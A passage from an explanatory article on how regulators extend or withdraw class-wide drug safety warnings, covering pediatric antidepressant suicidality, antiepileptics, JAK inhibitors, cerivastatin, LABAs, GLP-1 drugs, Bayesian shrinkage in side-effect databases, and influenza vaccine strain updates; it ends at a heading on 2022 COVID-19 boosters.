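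British regulators acted drug by drug. They ruled out paroxetine for depressed children in June 2003, and then venlafaxine (Effexor) after its manufacturer found a similar signal. They eventually advised against giving under-18s any antidepressant except fluoxetine, as HealthDay's *Antidepressants May Be Tied to Modest Suicide Risk in Children* reported.

The American search began with text matching. *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults*, a later study by Stone, Laughren and colleagues, describes the same approach. Companies searched their adverse event records for strings such as "suic", "overdos", "cut" and "gas", then removed false matches such as "epigastric pain", which contains "gas".

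The drug companies had classified events inconsistently. One had counted a girl who slapped herself in the face as a suicide attempt, while companies could label a real attempt "emotional lability". The FDA therefore hired suicide experts at Columbia University to reclassify the events from written descriptions, without knowing which patients had taken the drug. This applied the same definition to every trial and kept knowledge of the treatment from influencing the count. Pooled AI audits would need a similar step if each developer had its own definition of a harmful reply.

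The reclassification took months. Andrew Mosholder, an FDA epidemiologist, had already found a roughly doubled risk using the companies' classifications. His superiors doubted those classifications and decided he would not present the result at an advisory meeting in February 2004. The new classification led to much the same estimate, though nobody could have been sure of that beforehand.

### The pooled result

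Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin published the FDA's analysis in 2006 as *Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated with Antidepressant Drugs*. It covered 24 placebo-controlled trials of nine drugs, with 4,582 patients in total. Sixteen trials were for major depression, and the rest were for anxiety disorders, obsessive-compulsive disorder or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Most of the 24 trials lasted a few months or less.

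The analysts compared each trial's drug group with its own placebo group and then combined the comparisons. If the children in one trial were more severely ill than those in another, that difference affected both of the trial's groups. Pooling the raw rates would have mixed the effect of the drugs with differences between the trials' patients.

The risk ratio (the risk on the drug divided by the risk on placebo) was 1.95, with a 95% interval from 1.28 to 2.98. It rose to 2.19 (1.50 to 3.19) when the analysts also counted possibly suicidal events. About 4% of patients on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo. No patient died by suicide, but the trials were far too small to show whether the drugs affected the risk of suicide. By the rule of three, no suicides in 4,582 patients is compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 1,500 over the length of a trial.

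The results for individual drugs were much less certain:

| Drug | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fluvoxamine (Luvox) | 5.52 | 0.27–112.55 |
| Venlafaxine (Effexor) | 4.97 | 1.09–22.72 |
| Paroxetine (Paxil) | 2.65 | 1.00–7.02 |
| Mirtazapine (Remeron) | 1.58 | 0.06–38.37 |
| Fluoxetine (Prozac) | 1.52 | 0.75–3.09 |
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 1.48 | 0.42–5.24 |
| Citalopram (Celexa) | 1.37 | 0.53–3.50 |
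| Nefazodone (Serzone), bupropion (Wellbutrin) | no events | – |
| All drugs | 1.95 | 1.28–2.98 |

Only venlafaxine's interval is clearly above 1, and paroxetine's just touches 1. Of the 24 trials, only a publicly funded trial of fluoxetine had a significant result.

One would expect this even if every drug doubled the risk. A trial needs about 1,140 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%. The nine drugs averaged about 510 patients each across both groups, which gives a chance of about 26%. A regulator that waited for a significant result for each drug would probably have missed the increase for most of the drugs.

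The estimates range from 1.37 to 5.52, but they vary no more than chance would explain. If all seven drugs had the same effect, results at least this scattered would occur about 75% of the time. The best-fitting value of τ, the spread between the drugs' true effects, is therefore zero. As with the AI versions in the earlier example, this doesn't prove that the true effects are the same. Fluvoxamine's interval, for example, allows a true ratio anywhere from about a quarter to about a hundred.

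### How well the result holds up

The paroxetine trials prompted the FDA to look for a risk, so using them again to confirm that risk overstates the evidence. A rough calculation from the table, excluding paroxetine, gives a pooled ratio of 1.7, with an interval from 1.06 to 2.8. The other manufacturers' data therefore support the signal independently, though they barely reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

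Leaving out venlafaxine as well lowers the ratio to 1.5, with an interval from 0.9 to 2.5. This estimate is biased downward, because it leaves out a drug for having a high result. But it shows how little the trials could establish about the remaining drugs. Fluoxetine alone supplies 37% of the statistical information in the table, while fluvoxamine and mirtazapine together supply about 4%.

In *Do Antidepressants Cause Suicidality in Children?*, Kaizar and Greenhouse reanalysed the FDA's data with a Bayesian hierarchical model. They found an association in trials of SSRIs for major depression but no evidence of one in the remaining trials, and they judged the evidence for a causal link weak. Their result gives good reason to doubt that one risk ratio fits every drug and illness, but it doesn't show that the other drugs were safe, because splitting a small set of events leaves little chance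 of finding a risk in the smaller part.

The increase appeared in adverse event reports but not in questionnaires. In 17 trials, staff regularly asked patients about suicidal thoughts, and the answers gave a ratio of about 0.9. The Hospitalist's *Safe use of SSRIs in young adults* calls the FDA's paediatric findings contradictory. Patients on a drug may have talked to staff more often because of side effects, and so mentioned suicidal thoughts more often. Or the questionnaires, given at scheduled visits, could have missed a brief crisis or a patient who dropped out after one. The trial data aren't enough to fully distinguish between these explanations.

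Later pooled analyses mostly found a smaller increase. *Clinical response and risk for reported suicidal ideation and suicide attempts* (*JAMA*, 2007) covered 27 trials and put the difference between drug and placebo at 0.7 percentage points. *Risk and Protective Factors of Self-harm and Suicidality in Adolescents* lists two further estimates from randomised trials, an odds ratio of 1.70 (1.13 to 2.54) and a risk ratio of 1.58 (1.02 to 2.45). But *Risk of Suicidal Behaviors and Antidepressant Exposure Among Children and Adolescents* cites several recent analyses that found no significant risk for any drug except venlafaxine. The original estimate of a doubling was probably somewhat too high, although the direction of the effect has been fairly consistent.

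### Why the warning covered every antidepressant

Two FDA advisory committees met jointly on 13 and 14 September 2004 and concluded that the increased risk applied to all nine drugs in the analysis. They also recommended a warning on antidepressants that had not been tested in controlled trials in children, because the available data couldn't rule out a risk for any single drug.

Warning about all antidepressants put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted a drug exempted. If the FDA had warned only about drugs with significant results, venlafaxine and perhaps paroxetine would have carried the warning. Doctors might then have switched children to drugs with less evidence, believing them safer. Nefazodone and bupropion, which had no events in the paediatric trials, would have looked safest, although they had too little data to show that they were.

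A hierarchical model gives some support for including the untested drugs in the warning. Suppose the trials measured a real effect and an untested drug is exchangeable with the seven in the table that have estimates, meaning that nothing sets it apart from them. The chance that it raises the risk is then about 88% if τ is 0.5 and about 75% if τ is 1. These figures make a warning reasonable, but they would be a poor basis for telling a patient how large the risk is.

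HealthDay (2004) reported that the committees voted 25–0 for a clearly stated warning. They split 15–8 in favour of putting it in a box. In *FDA panel urges "black box" warning for antidepressants*, Lenzer quoted an FDA official who noted that the agency was less likely to follow a split vote.

Wayne Goodman, the committee's chairman, argued that a boxed warning would "raise the threshold" for prescribing, as Contemporary Pediatrics reported. Supporters of the warning also doubted that the drugs helped children much. Only 3 of 15 trials in childhood depression had shown a statistically significant benefit.

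One member who favoured the boxed warning calculated that chance alone would produce the broader pooled ratio of 2.19 about one time in 20,000. Others worried that there were few events and that the trials weren't designed to study suicidality and recorded it in different ways. He replied that small samples and misclassified events make a real difference harder to find, so finding one anyway was more convincing. He was right about errors that affect both groups equally, but his reply doesn't address the concern that side effects might lead patients on a drug to report more events.

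Opponents mainly feared that the boxed warning would keep depressed children from getting treatment. Depression is itself a major cause of suicide, so even an accurate warning could lead to deaths. The Washington Times (2004) reported that Goodman, too, cautioned that strong warnings might cause a backlash. The committees advised against banning the drugs for children, because some patients could benefit from them.

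The FDA followed the majority and ordered the change on 15 October 2004 (Leslie, Newman and colleagues, 2005, *The Food and Drug Administration's Deliberations on Antidepressant Use in Pediatric Patients*). The new labels appeared early in 2005. They gave the average risks of 4% and 2%, and advised doctors to weigh the risk against the child's need for treatment and to watch patients closely. Pharmacists also had to give families a guide to the risks. A single pair of averages was easy to understand, but it gave the same numbers for fluoxetine and venlafaxine, which had very different estimates.

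### The extension to young adults

The committees also asked the FDA to look for the same effect in adults. Stone and colleagues assembled 372 trials with 99,231 participants, about twenty times as many as in the paediatric analysis. This time the companies themselves had the events classified, using the Columbia method and raters who didn't know which treatment each patient had received.

For adults as a whole, the odds ratio for suicidal thoughts or behaviour was 0.85, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.02. (An odds ratio is close to a risk ratio when events are rare.) That average concealed a strong pattern by age among patients with psychiatric conditions:

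| Age | Suicidal thoughts or behaviour | Suicidal behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.62 (0.97–2.71) | 2.30 (1.04–5.09) |
| 25–64 | 0.79 (0.64–0.98) | 0.87 (0.58–1.29) |
| 65 and over | 0.37 (0.18–0.76) | 0.06 (0.01–0.58) |

When the researchers treated age as a continuous variable, the odds ratio for suicidal thoughts or behaviour fell by 2.6% with each year of age. Across a 40-year age difference, that would reduce the ratio by about two-thirds.

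For suicidal thoughts or behaviour, the interval for young adults narrowly included no effect. Whether to treat the result as a real risk depended on which other age group seemed more relevant. Pooling the under-25s with children gives a ratio of about 1.8 (interval 1.3 to 2.5), while pooling them with adults aged 25 to 64 gives about 0.88 (0.72 to 1.07). The steady decline in the ratio with age favours the comparison with children, and the researchers had planned in advance to look at young adults because of the paediatric findings.

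The adult and paediatric trials tested mostly the same drugs, but the effect depended on who took them. An analyst who had asked only whether the drugs were related would have missed this difference.

Stone and colleagues also compared the drugs with one another and found no significant differences between drugs or drug classes overall, but some indication of differences among the SSRIs. This result supports a class-wide warning better than the paediatric trials could, because the adult dataset was much larger. Deaths were still too rare to analyse with any confidence. There were eight suicides, and the odds ratio of 2.13 had an interval from 0.41 to 10.99.

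In December 2006, an advisory committee recommended extending the boxed warning to young adults, according to *Relationship Between Antidepressants and Suicide Attempts*. The FDA extended it to those aged 18 to 24 in May 2007 and added text about the benefits of treating depression and the suicide risk of leaving it untreated. By then the agency was concerned about falling prescriptions and rising youth suicides.

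### The dispute over what the warning did

Goodman wanted the warning to raise the threshold for prescribing, so a fall in prescriptions doesn't by itself mean that the warning failed. The harm would be to children who needed treatment and didn't get it.

The early effect on prescribing was unclear. At the September 2004 meeting, the FDA presented figures showing that antidepressant prescriptions rose 7% in the six months after the February meeting and the subsequent warnings, but figures from Medco, a company that manages prescription benefits, showed a fall. Later figures were less ambiguous. A timeline published by MDedge, a medical news service, shows fewer diagnoses of childhood depression, fewer prescriptions, and an 11% rise in suicides.

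Lu and colleagues published the best-known figures supporting the accusation in the *BMJ* in 2014. They used records from 11 US health plans, covering about 1.1 million adolescents and 1.4 million adults aged 18 to 29. By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below the projected level in adolescents and 24% below it in young adults. Poisonings with psychotropic drugs, which include antidepressants and tranquillisers, were 22% above the projected level in adolescents and 34% above it in young adults. Suicides did not change significantly in any age group.

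The researchers used poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts because medical records often fail to state a patient's intent. Barber, Azrael and Miller objected in the same journal that this was a poor measure because it includes accidental poisonings and misses attempts by other means. A rise in the misuse of psychotropic drugs could also increase poisonings without any change in suicide attempts. They pointed out that national hospital data and surveys of school pupils showed no corresponding rise in attempts.

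The projected levels are another weakness. This design, an interrupted time series, extends the trend from before the warning and treats any departure from it as the warning's effect, but growth might have slowed without a warning. If prescribing had been growing by 10% a year and then levelled off, the method would show a 17% shortfall after two years, though no fewer patients were taking the drugs. The FDA also issued several warnings between 2003 and 2007, amid heavy press coverage, so it is hard to separate the boxed warning's effect from that of everything else parents and doctors heard.

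In a 2024 *Health Affairs* paper, Soumerai and colleagues reviewed studies published over two decades. According to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, they reported that after the warnings, doctor visits for depression fell by 20% to 40% and antidepressant use by 20% to 50%, while psychotropic drug poisonings and suicides rose abruptly. In a press release quoted by The Hospitalist, Soumerai said that the consistency of these harms, and the lack of observed benefits, showed that this was "not a coincidence". He and his colleagues want the FDA to replace the boxed warning with a routine one.

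Agreement across studies is less persuasive when they share a design and sometimes the same national events, because anything else that changed in the United States at about the same time would have affected them all. The longer trend in deaths also fits poorly with the claim that the warning increased suicides. US government statistics show that the suicide rate at ages 10 to 24 was roughly stable from 2000 to 2007, despite a rise in 2004, and then rose 57% by 2018. A sudden effect of the warning should have appeared mainly before that later rise began.

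*Duty to Warn*, a 2020 commentary, defends the boxed warning, arguing that randomised trials control for other causes better than national trends do. It adds that, in more recent data, suicide attempts and deaths among young Americans have risen along with prescriptions. But that comparison, like the one it opposes, doesn't control for other causes, since doctors may prescribe more because more young people are depressed. Laughren similarly noted in 2006 that studies linking higher SSRI sales to fewer suicides can't establish cause and effect.

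The trial evidence that antidepressants increase suicidality in young people is therefore stronger than the population evidence that the warning caused harm. The fall in treatment is better established than any resulting rise in suicides. A class-wide warning can discourage use of the safest product along with the others, so a regulator should decide before issuing one what data it will use to measure the effects.

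### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Critics of the boxed warning still want it changed. In the University of Cincinnati's *Should the FDA reconsider antidepressant boxed warnings?* (2025), the psychiatrist Jeffrey Strawn said the warnings had not been useful and the FDA should re-evaluate them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2026 that the warnings had increased youth suicide. George Dawson and Pies concluded in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (2026) that antidepressants appear protective overall in adults and don't increase completed suicide in younger people. Their conclusion about younger people is compatible with the trials' finding of more suicidal thoughts and behaviour, because those trials had no deaths to compare.

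The boxed warning remains in force, according to patient guidance from Ignite Healthwise current to April 2026. In May, the US health department announced a plan to reduce what it calls psychiatric overprescribing. The plan doesn't ban antidepressants or tell current patients to stop taking them (Reason, *The Government Doesn't Know Whether You Need Antidepressants*, 2026). Responding for a suicide-prevention foundation, Moutier (2026) wrote in *AFSP Statement on the Importance of Antidepressants and Evidence-Based Treatment* that fear of these treatments had already reduced the diagnosis and treatment of depression.

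On 15 October, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced new patient information for antidepressants, with more prominent warnings. According to the Hungarian news report *Komoly kockázatai lehetnek ennek a gyógyszernek, figyelmeztetnek az orvosok* (Origo, 2026), the leaflets will include boxed warnings and should appear in 2027. Doctors will also have to discuss suicidal thoughts and behaviour with patients when they start treatment or change the dose. The regulator says it doesn't want to discourage appropriate use, and that the benefits outweigh the risks for the vast majority of patients.

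The FDA sometimes withdraws warnings of this kind. HealthDay's *FDA Moves to Remove Suicide Warnings From GLP-1 Weight Loss Drugs* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the agency asked manufacturers to remove suicidality warnings from a group of weight-loss drugs, after pooling 91 trials with 107,910 patients and finding no increased risk. More such trials of antidepressants would help show which ones carry a risk, but they couldn't settle Soumerai's complaint, which is about what doctors and parents do after reading the warning.

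## Deciding which drugs in a class a warning covers

A regulator can extend a warning from some drugs in a class to all of them because the drugs work the same way, because their risk estimates agree, or because nobody has enough data to exempt any of them. The antidepressant warning rested mainly on the last two reasons.

In *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011), the FDA asks for reasonable evidence, but not proof, that a drug causes a reaction before a warning goes on the label. That evidence can include related drugs causing the same reaction. A label can also warn of a reaction that nobody has seen with the drug if the drug's pharmacology, chemistry or class makes the reaction likely and the label states that it hasn't been observed. To justify a contraindication, which rules out using the drug in a particular situation, an unobserved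 reaction must be "highly likely" and its risk must outweigh any benefit.

The FDA usually bases boxed warnings on observed harm, but it makes exceptions. If drugs in a class seriously harm fetal development, it would usually put a boxed warning on every member, including those with no observed cases. It can also put a boxed warning on just one drug in a class if only that drug carries a particular risk.

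Congress gave the FDA explicit power to require safety changes to labels in 2007. In a draft revision of *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), the agency says it intends to write to every affected company on the same day. Each company has 30 days to propose new wording or argue that its product doesn't need the change. If the FDA accepts a company's argument, it exempts that product and continues the process for the others. If not, it can order the change and seek fines of up to $250,000 per violation.

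### Antiepileptic drugs

In December 2008, the FDA used this power to require a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour on all antiepileptic drugs. Its *Statistical Review and Evaluation* (2008) pooled 199 placebo-controlled trials of 11 drugs, with 27,863 patients on a drug and 16,029 on placebo. Reviewers fixed the definitions and methods before the analysis and compared patients only within the same trial. The odds ratio for suicidal thoughts or behaviour was 1.80 (95% interval 1.24 to 2.66), and the rate was higher on the drugs by about 1.9 cases per 1,000 patients. Four patients on a drug died by suicide, and none on placebo did.

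Only topiramate (odds ratio 2.53, interval 1.21 to 5.85) and lamotrigine (2.08, 1.03 to 4.40) had significant results on their own. Carbamazepine and divalproex had odds ratios below 1, and felbamate had no events. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that chance alone would produce differences between the drugs at least this large about two-thirds of the time.

Lamotrigine shows how easily new data could have changed a drug-by-drug list. In November 2007, its manufacturer submitted three more trials, in which one patient on lamotrigine and eight on placebo had an event. It also reported four events missing from earlier submissions. Because the FDA had told companies not to submit unfinished trials, it left these data out of the main analysis and reported them separately. Including them lowered lamotrigine's odds ratio to 1.32 (0.75 to 2.38) and the overall ratio to 1.55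 (1.09 to 2.21). A regulator that warned only about drugs with significant results would have had to drop lamotrigine from its list, even though the overall result for the class was still significant.

Antiepileptic drugs act on the brain in different ways. In *Suicidal Behavior and Ideation and Antiepileptic Drugs* (2008), the FDA treated that as a reason for a broad warning, because the increase in suicidal thoughts and behavior was generally consistent across them. *The FDA alert on suicidality and antiepileptic drugs* (2009) objects that the agency had grouped drugs with different mechanisms and very different relative risks. The objection has some force, because without a shared mechanism the warning depends almost entirely on the risk estimates, and most of those were too imprecise to show whether the drugs carried similar risks.

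Divalproex had the best claim to an exemption, with an odds ratio of 0.72 (0.29 to 1.84). The hierarchical model from the earlier examples, applied roughly to the published results, gives different answers depending on the between-drug spread τ:

| τ | Estimated odds ratio for divalproex | Chance that it raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 57% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 34% |
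| No borrowing | 0.7 | 24% |

The trial data weren't enough to determine which value of τ was right. If the drugs differ little, divalproex's low result was mostly chance and the warning belongs on its label. If they differ a lot, the FDA may have warned patients about a drug that was safe in this respect.

The FDA's advisers agreed that there was a risk but opposed a boxed warning, as Psychiatric News reported in *FDA Committees Advise Against Black-Box Warning on Antiepileptics*. The FDA instead chose an ordinary warning and a guide for patients, which reduced the harm of including a drug by mistake.

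Later evidence conflicted with the FDA's trials on which patients were at risk. In a study of 5.1 million British patients, described in Psychiatric News, Arana and colleagues found no increase among people taking the drugs for epilepsy (odds ratio 0.59) but did find one among people with depression. In the FDA's trials, epilepsy patients had an odds ratio of 3.53, higher than for patients treated for psychiatric or other conditions. The trials were randomized, which makes them better evidence of cause, but the epilepsy ratio came from only 27 events. As with the antidepressants, the risk may vary more between patients than between drugs.

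### JAK inhibitors

The 2021 warning on JAK inhibitors relied much more on mechanism. These drugs treat rheumatoid arthritis and other inflammatory diseases by blocking Janus kinases, enzymes that carry signals inside immune cells. The FDA had required a safety trial of one JAK inhibitor, tofacitinib, in 4,362 arthritis patients aged 50 or over with at least one other cardiovascular risk factor. Patients took either a TNF inhibitor, which is an older type of arthritis drug, or one of two doses of tofacitinib, and researchers followed them for a median of four years.

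Ytterberg and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022. Cancer developed in 4.2% of patients on tofacitinib and 2.9% of those on a TNF inhibitor, a hazard ratio of 1.48 (confidence interval 1.04 to 2.09). For heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, the figures were 3.4% and 2.5%, a ratio of 1.33 (0.91 to 1.94). The second interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, but it also includes ratios above 1.8, which the trial was designed to rule out.

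In September 2021, the FDA required boxed warnings about these risks on tofacitinib and two other drugs in its class, baricitinib and upadacitinib. It included the other two because they shared tofacitinib's mechanism and nobody had tested them in a similar trial. It also limited all three to patients for whom TNF inhibitors had failed or caused intolerable side effects.

Results from a single tested drug give weak statistical support for extending a warning to related drugs. If we take the cancer result at face value, the chance that an exchangeable relative also raises the risk is about 80% when τ is 0.3 and about 61% when τ is 1. Testing tofacitinib in more patients would hardly change the 61% figure, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the drugs. The pharmacological argument therefore has to justify assuming a small τ. If that argument is wrong, patients lose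 early access to a drug that might have suited them.

The FDA also had to judge which drugs belonged to the class. It left out ruxolitinib and fedratinib, which block the same family of enzymes but were approved at the time mainly for blood disorders. In 2022, it approved deucravacitinib without a boxed warning. That drug blocks one member of the family by binding to a different part of the enzyme than the other drugs do. Because drugs can share a mechanism to varying degrees, a company with a new product has an incentive to describe its mechanism narrowly.

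### Cerivastatin

A class-wide warning can also be too weak for one drug in the class. All statins, which lower cholesterol, can in rare cases cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can damage the kidneys and kill. Doctors already knew this when Bayer introduced the statin cerivastatin in the late 1990s. Bayer withdrew it in August 2001, after reports of 31 deaths in the United States.

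Staffa, Chang and Green compared the statins in a 2002 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using reports of fatal rhabdomyolysis sent to the FDA:

| Statin | Deaths reported | Deaths per million prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cerivastatin | 31 | 3.16 |
| Lovastatin | 19 | 0.19 |
| Simvastatin | 14 | 0.12 |
| Atorvastatin | 6 | 0.04 |
| Pravastatin | 3 | 0.04 |
| Fluvastatin | 0 | 0 |
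| All statins | 73 | 0.15 |

Cerivastatin accounted for 2% of statin prescriptions but 42% of the deaths. The class average of 0.15 is about a twentieth of cerivastatin's rate and higher than the rate for most other statins. Doctors may report problems with new drugs more readily than with old ones, but that could hardly explain a rate at least 16 times that of any other statin.

The warning that statins can damage muscle was true of every statin, but it gave doctors no reason to choose another one over cerivastatin. Some of the danger came from combining cerivastatin with gemfibrozil, another cholesterol drug, which 12 of the 31 patients who died were taking. The other 19 deaths alone would still give cerivastatin a rate of about 1.9 per million, ten times lovastatin's. The drugs' shared mechanism justified a general warning, but it was not evidence that their risks were similar in size.

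### What it takes to remove a warning

Inhaled long-acting beta-agonists (LABAs) relax the airways in asthma. In a trial of 26,355 patients, 13 patients on the LABA salmeterol and 3 on placebo died of asthma within 28 weeks. The FDA put boxed warnings on salmeterol products in 2003 and later on products containing another LABA, formoterol. The warnings also covered inhalers that combine a LABA with a steroid, although fewer than half of the trial's patients were using inhaled steroids when they enrolled.

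In 2008, the FDA pooled 110 trials and found evidence that the steroid mattered. LABA groups had about 3.6 extra serious asthma events per 1,000 patients in comparisons where they weren't assigned a steroid, and 0.25 extra where both groups received one. The confidence interval for the second estimate went up to 2.2, so it wasn't precise enough to exempt the combinations. In 2011, the agency therefore ordered companies to run large safety trials.

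Four trials with about 41,000 patients compared the combinations with steroids alone. In 2018, Busse and colleagues combined the three trials in teenagers and adults with data from a separate, small formoterol trial that had stopped early. Of about 18,000 patients in each group, 119 on a combination and 108 on a steroid alone died of asthma, were hospitalized for it or needed a breathing tube. The risk ratio was 1.09 (0.83 to 1.43), and patients on a combination had fewer asthma attacks overall. The FDA removed the boxed warning from the combinations in December 2017 and kept it on LABAs sold alone.

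On 13 January, the FDA (2026) asked companies to remove a warning about suicidality that the GLP-1 weight-loss drugs Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound had carried since approval. The warning came from reports about various older weight-loss medicines. The FDA had in effect defined the class by what patients took the drug for. Versions of the GLP-1 drugs approved for diabetes never had the warning, so semaglutide carried it when sold as Wegovy but not as Ozempic.

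The FDA started a review in July 2023 after receiving reports of suicidality in GLP-1 users. Deccan Herald's *US FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight loss drugs* (2026) recounts that a preliminary analysis found no link, but that in 2024 the agency still couldn't rule out a small risk because the data were limited. The FDA then pooled the 91 trials and found no increase in suicidality, anxiety, depression or psychosis. It also found no increase in self-harm when it compared about 1.16 million people with diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug with about 1.08 million who had started another type of diabetes drug.

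| Warning | Evidence for adding it | Evidence for removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma deaths, LABA–steroid combinations | One trial of salmeterol with 16 asthma deaths | Four trials of the combinations with about 41,000 patients |
| Suicidality, GLP-1 drugs for weight loss | Reports about older weight-loss drugs | 91 trials with 107,910 patients, and records of 2.2 million people |

Statistics alone don't require such a large difference. In a trial with two equal groups and rare events, the number of events needed for a 90% chance of ruling out a risk ratio of *R*, when the drug is in fact harmless, is about

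$$E \approx \frac{4\,(1.96+1.28)^2}{(\ln R)^2}$$

Ruling out a doubling of risk takes about 87 events, the same number needed for a 90% chance of detecting one. At the event rate in the LABA trials, that means about 14,000 patients. Ruling out a 20% increase takes about 1,260 events and 200,000 patients. No trial can show that the increase is exactly zero, so a regulator has to decide how large an increase it wants to rule out.

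Regulators add class-wide warnings without testing each product but usually want direct data before removing them. That is reasonable when missing a risk would do more harm than an unnecessary warning. But products can keep a warning for years because nobody has paid for the trials, as the LABA combinations did until the FDA required companies to run them. Regulators could reduce this problem by stating, when they add a warning, what trial result would lead them to remove it.

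### Shrinkage in databases of reported side effects

Most signals start with spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies send when they suspect a drug caused harm. Nobody knows how many patients took the drug without trouble, so analysts compare reports with one another. If nausea makes up 5% of all reports in the database and a drug has 200 reports, analysts would expect 10 of them to be for nausea. If 30 are, the ratio of observed to expected reports is 3.

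This ratio is unreliable for rare combinations. One report where 0.01 were expected gives a ratio of 100, and a large database contains many such flukes. DuMouchel's *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) addresses tables with millions of drug–event pairs, most with a count of 0 or 1. The method treats the true ratio for each pair as a draw from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the whole table. In its simplest form, with *N* reports observed and *E* expected, the estimated ratio is

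$$\hat\lambda = \frac{N+\alpha}{E+\beta}$$

where α and β describe the common distribution. Take both to be 2. One report where 0.1 were expected has a raw ratio of 10 and an estimate of 1.4. With 300 reports where 30 were expected, the raw ratio is again 10, but the estimate is 9.4. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. It is the same partial pooling as in the hierarchical model, but with millions of pairs to show how much the ratios vary. The FDA adopted a method of this kind because simpler ratios make no allowance for small counts.

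An analyst can add levels to the model so that each estimate moves towards a more relevant average. Crooks, Prieto-Merino and Evans (2012), in *Identifying adverse events of vaccines using a Bayesian method*, did this for 15 childhood vaccines. They grouped side effects by medical similarity, so that reports of one digestive problem could inform the estimate for a related one. Among 655 combinations of vaccine and side effect, the raw analysis produced 132 signals. Adjusting for age, sex, year and country reduced them to 88, and adding the hierarchy then introduced four signals and removed three. Here, adjusting for confounders changed the results far more than adding the hierarchy did, though the study couldn't show which signals were real.

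The same mathematics would apply to a level for drug classes. A new statin with few reports would then move towards the average for statins and not towards the average for all drugs. This helps to detect a risk that the whole class shares, but it can hide a dangerous member. Suppose the other statins' death rate sets the expected number for cerivastatin, and compare a loose prior (α and β both 2) with a tight class prior (both 10), under which statins typically differ by about a third:

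| Cerivastatin prescriptions | Deaths reported | Deaths expected | Raw ratio | Loose prior | Tight class prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 | 0.09 | 34 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 9.8 million | 31 | 0.87 | 36 | 11.5 | 3.8 |

The first row assumes that deaths accumulated evenly. Three or more deaths in a million prescriptions would occur by chance only about once in 9,000 times, yet the tight prior shrinks a 34-fold excess to an unremarkable 1.3. Even after 31 deaths, the estimate understates the excess by a factor of nine. DuMouchel's full method guards against this by mixing two distributions, one of which allows for very large ratios, as a robust mixture prior does. A class level needs the same allowance, and analysts should check each drug's own count against what the class predicts before relying on the shrunken estimate.

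## Updated influenza and COVID-19 vaccines approved on earlier versions' evidence

Every summer the FDA approves influenza vaccines against new virus strains, usually without requiring a trial of the new version. The virus's two surface proteins, haemagglutinin and neuraminidase, keep changing, so last year's vaccine may protect poorly. A full trial of each updated vaccine would finish after the season it was meant for. The FDA therefore relies on evidence from the trials and use of earlier versions, provided the manufacturer changes only the strains.

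### How the FDA approves a new influenza strain

Weir and Gruber (2016), in *An overview of the regulation of influenza vaccines in the United States*, describe the process, which both of them worked on at the FDA:

1. In February, the World Health Organization recommends strains for the next northern winter. The FDA's vaccine advisers meet a few weeks later to recommend strains for the United States.
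2. Manufacturers receive viruses adapted to grow well in hens' eggs and produce their own stock. The FDA checks that the stock still matches the recommended strain.
3. Manufacturers produce the strains one after another until late May, usually starting the first before the recommendation is final. Meanwhile the FDA prepares the reagents that measure how much haemagglutinin a batch contains, and tests three to five early batches of each strain.
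4. The manufacturer files a supplement to its existing licence, much as makers of heart devices do. If the vaccine contains killed virus or laboratory-made protein, the supplement needs no clinical data on the new strain.
5. The FDA typically approves the updated vaccines by the end of July and then releases each batch after reviewing test results and samples.

The production method, dose and other ingredients stay the same. Tests on a batch show that it contains the right strain in the right amount, but they can't reveal a new side effect. Only the live vaccine, which contains weakened virus, needs a study in people, and that study uses about 300 adults to confirm that the new strain is weak enough. Even if none of 300 people had a particular harm, its true rate could still be 1%, by the rule of three.

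The FDA asks for more evidence when the change is larger:

| Change to a licensed influenza vaccine | Clinical evidence |
|---|---|
| New strain of a familiar subtype | None, or about 300 adults for the live vaccine |
| Fourth strain added to a three-strain vaccine | Trials of safety and antibody response |
| Subtype new to people, such as H5N1 | Trials of safety, dose and antibody response |
| Virus grown in dog kidney cells, not eggs | Trials showing that the vaccine is safe and prevents influenza |

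The 2009 pandemic virus was a borderline case between the first and third rows. It came from pigs and was unlike the strains then circulating, but it belonged to the H1N1 subtype, which seasonal vaccines already covered. The FDA treated the new vaccine as a strain change, so manufacturers didn't need trials before approval. Trials that took place anyway confirmed that the usual dose worked. Even with this shortcut, most of the vaccine arrived after infections had peaked. For subtypes new to people, the FDA wants manufacturers to license a prototype with its own clinical data before a pandemic, so that they can later swap in the pandemic strain.

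### Europe's small annual trials

The European Union used to require a trial for every strain change. Under guidance from the 1990s, each manufacturer vaccinated at least 50 adults aged 18 to 60 and 50 older people, and measured their antibodies about three weeks later. For each strain, the vaccine had to meet at least one of three criteria in the younger group: more than 40% of people showed a substantial rise in antibodies, the average level rose more than 2.5-fold, or more than 70% of people had antibody levels above one thought to protect them. The thresholds for older people were lower.

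European regulators dropped these trials in the mid-2010s because they learned little from the results. Laboratories measured antibodies differently, and nobody had shown that meeting the criteria predicted protection. A vaccine could also pass the third test just because most volunteers already had enough antibodies before the injection.

The trials provided even weaker evidence about safety. If a harm affects 1 person in 1,000, a trial of 100 people has less than a 10% chance of including a case. Regulators replaced the trials with closer monitoring at the start of each season, mainly to detect an unexpected increase in fever and other common reactions. This was sensible because far more people can be observed in the first weeks of vaccination than in a trial, although some of them will already have been harmed by the time monitoring detects a problem.

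### The 2022 COVID-19 boosters

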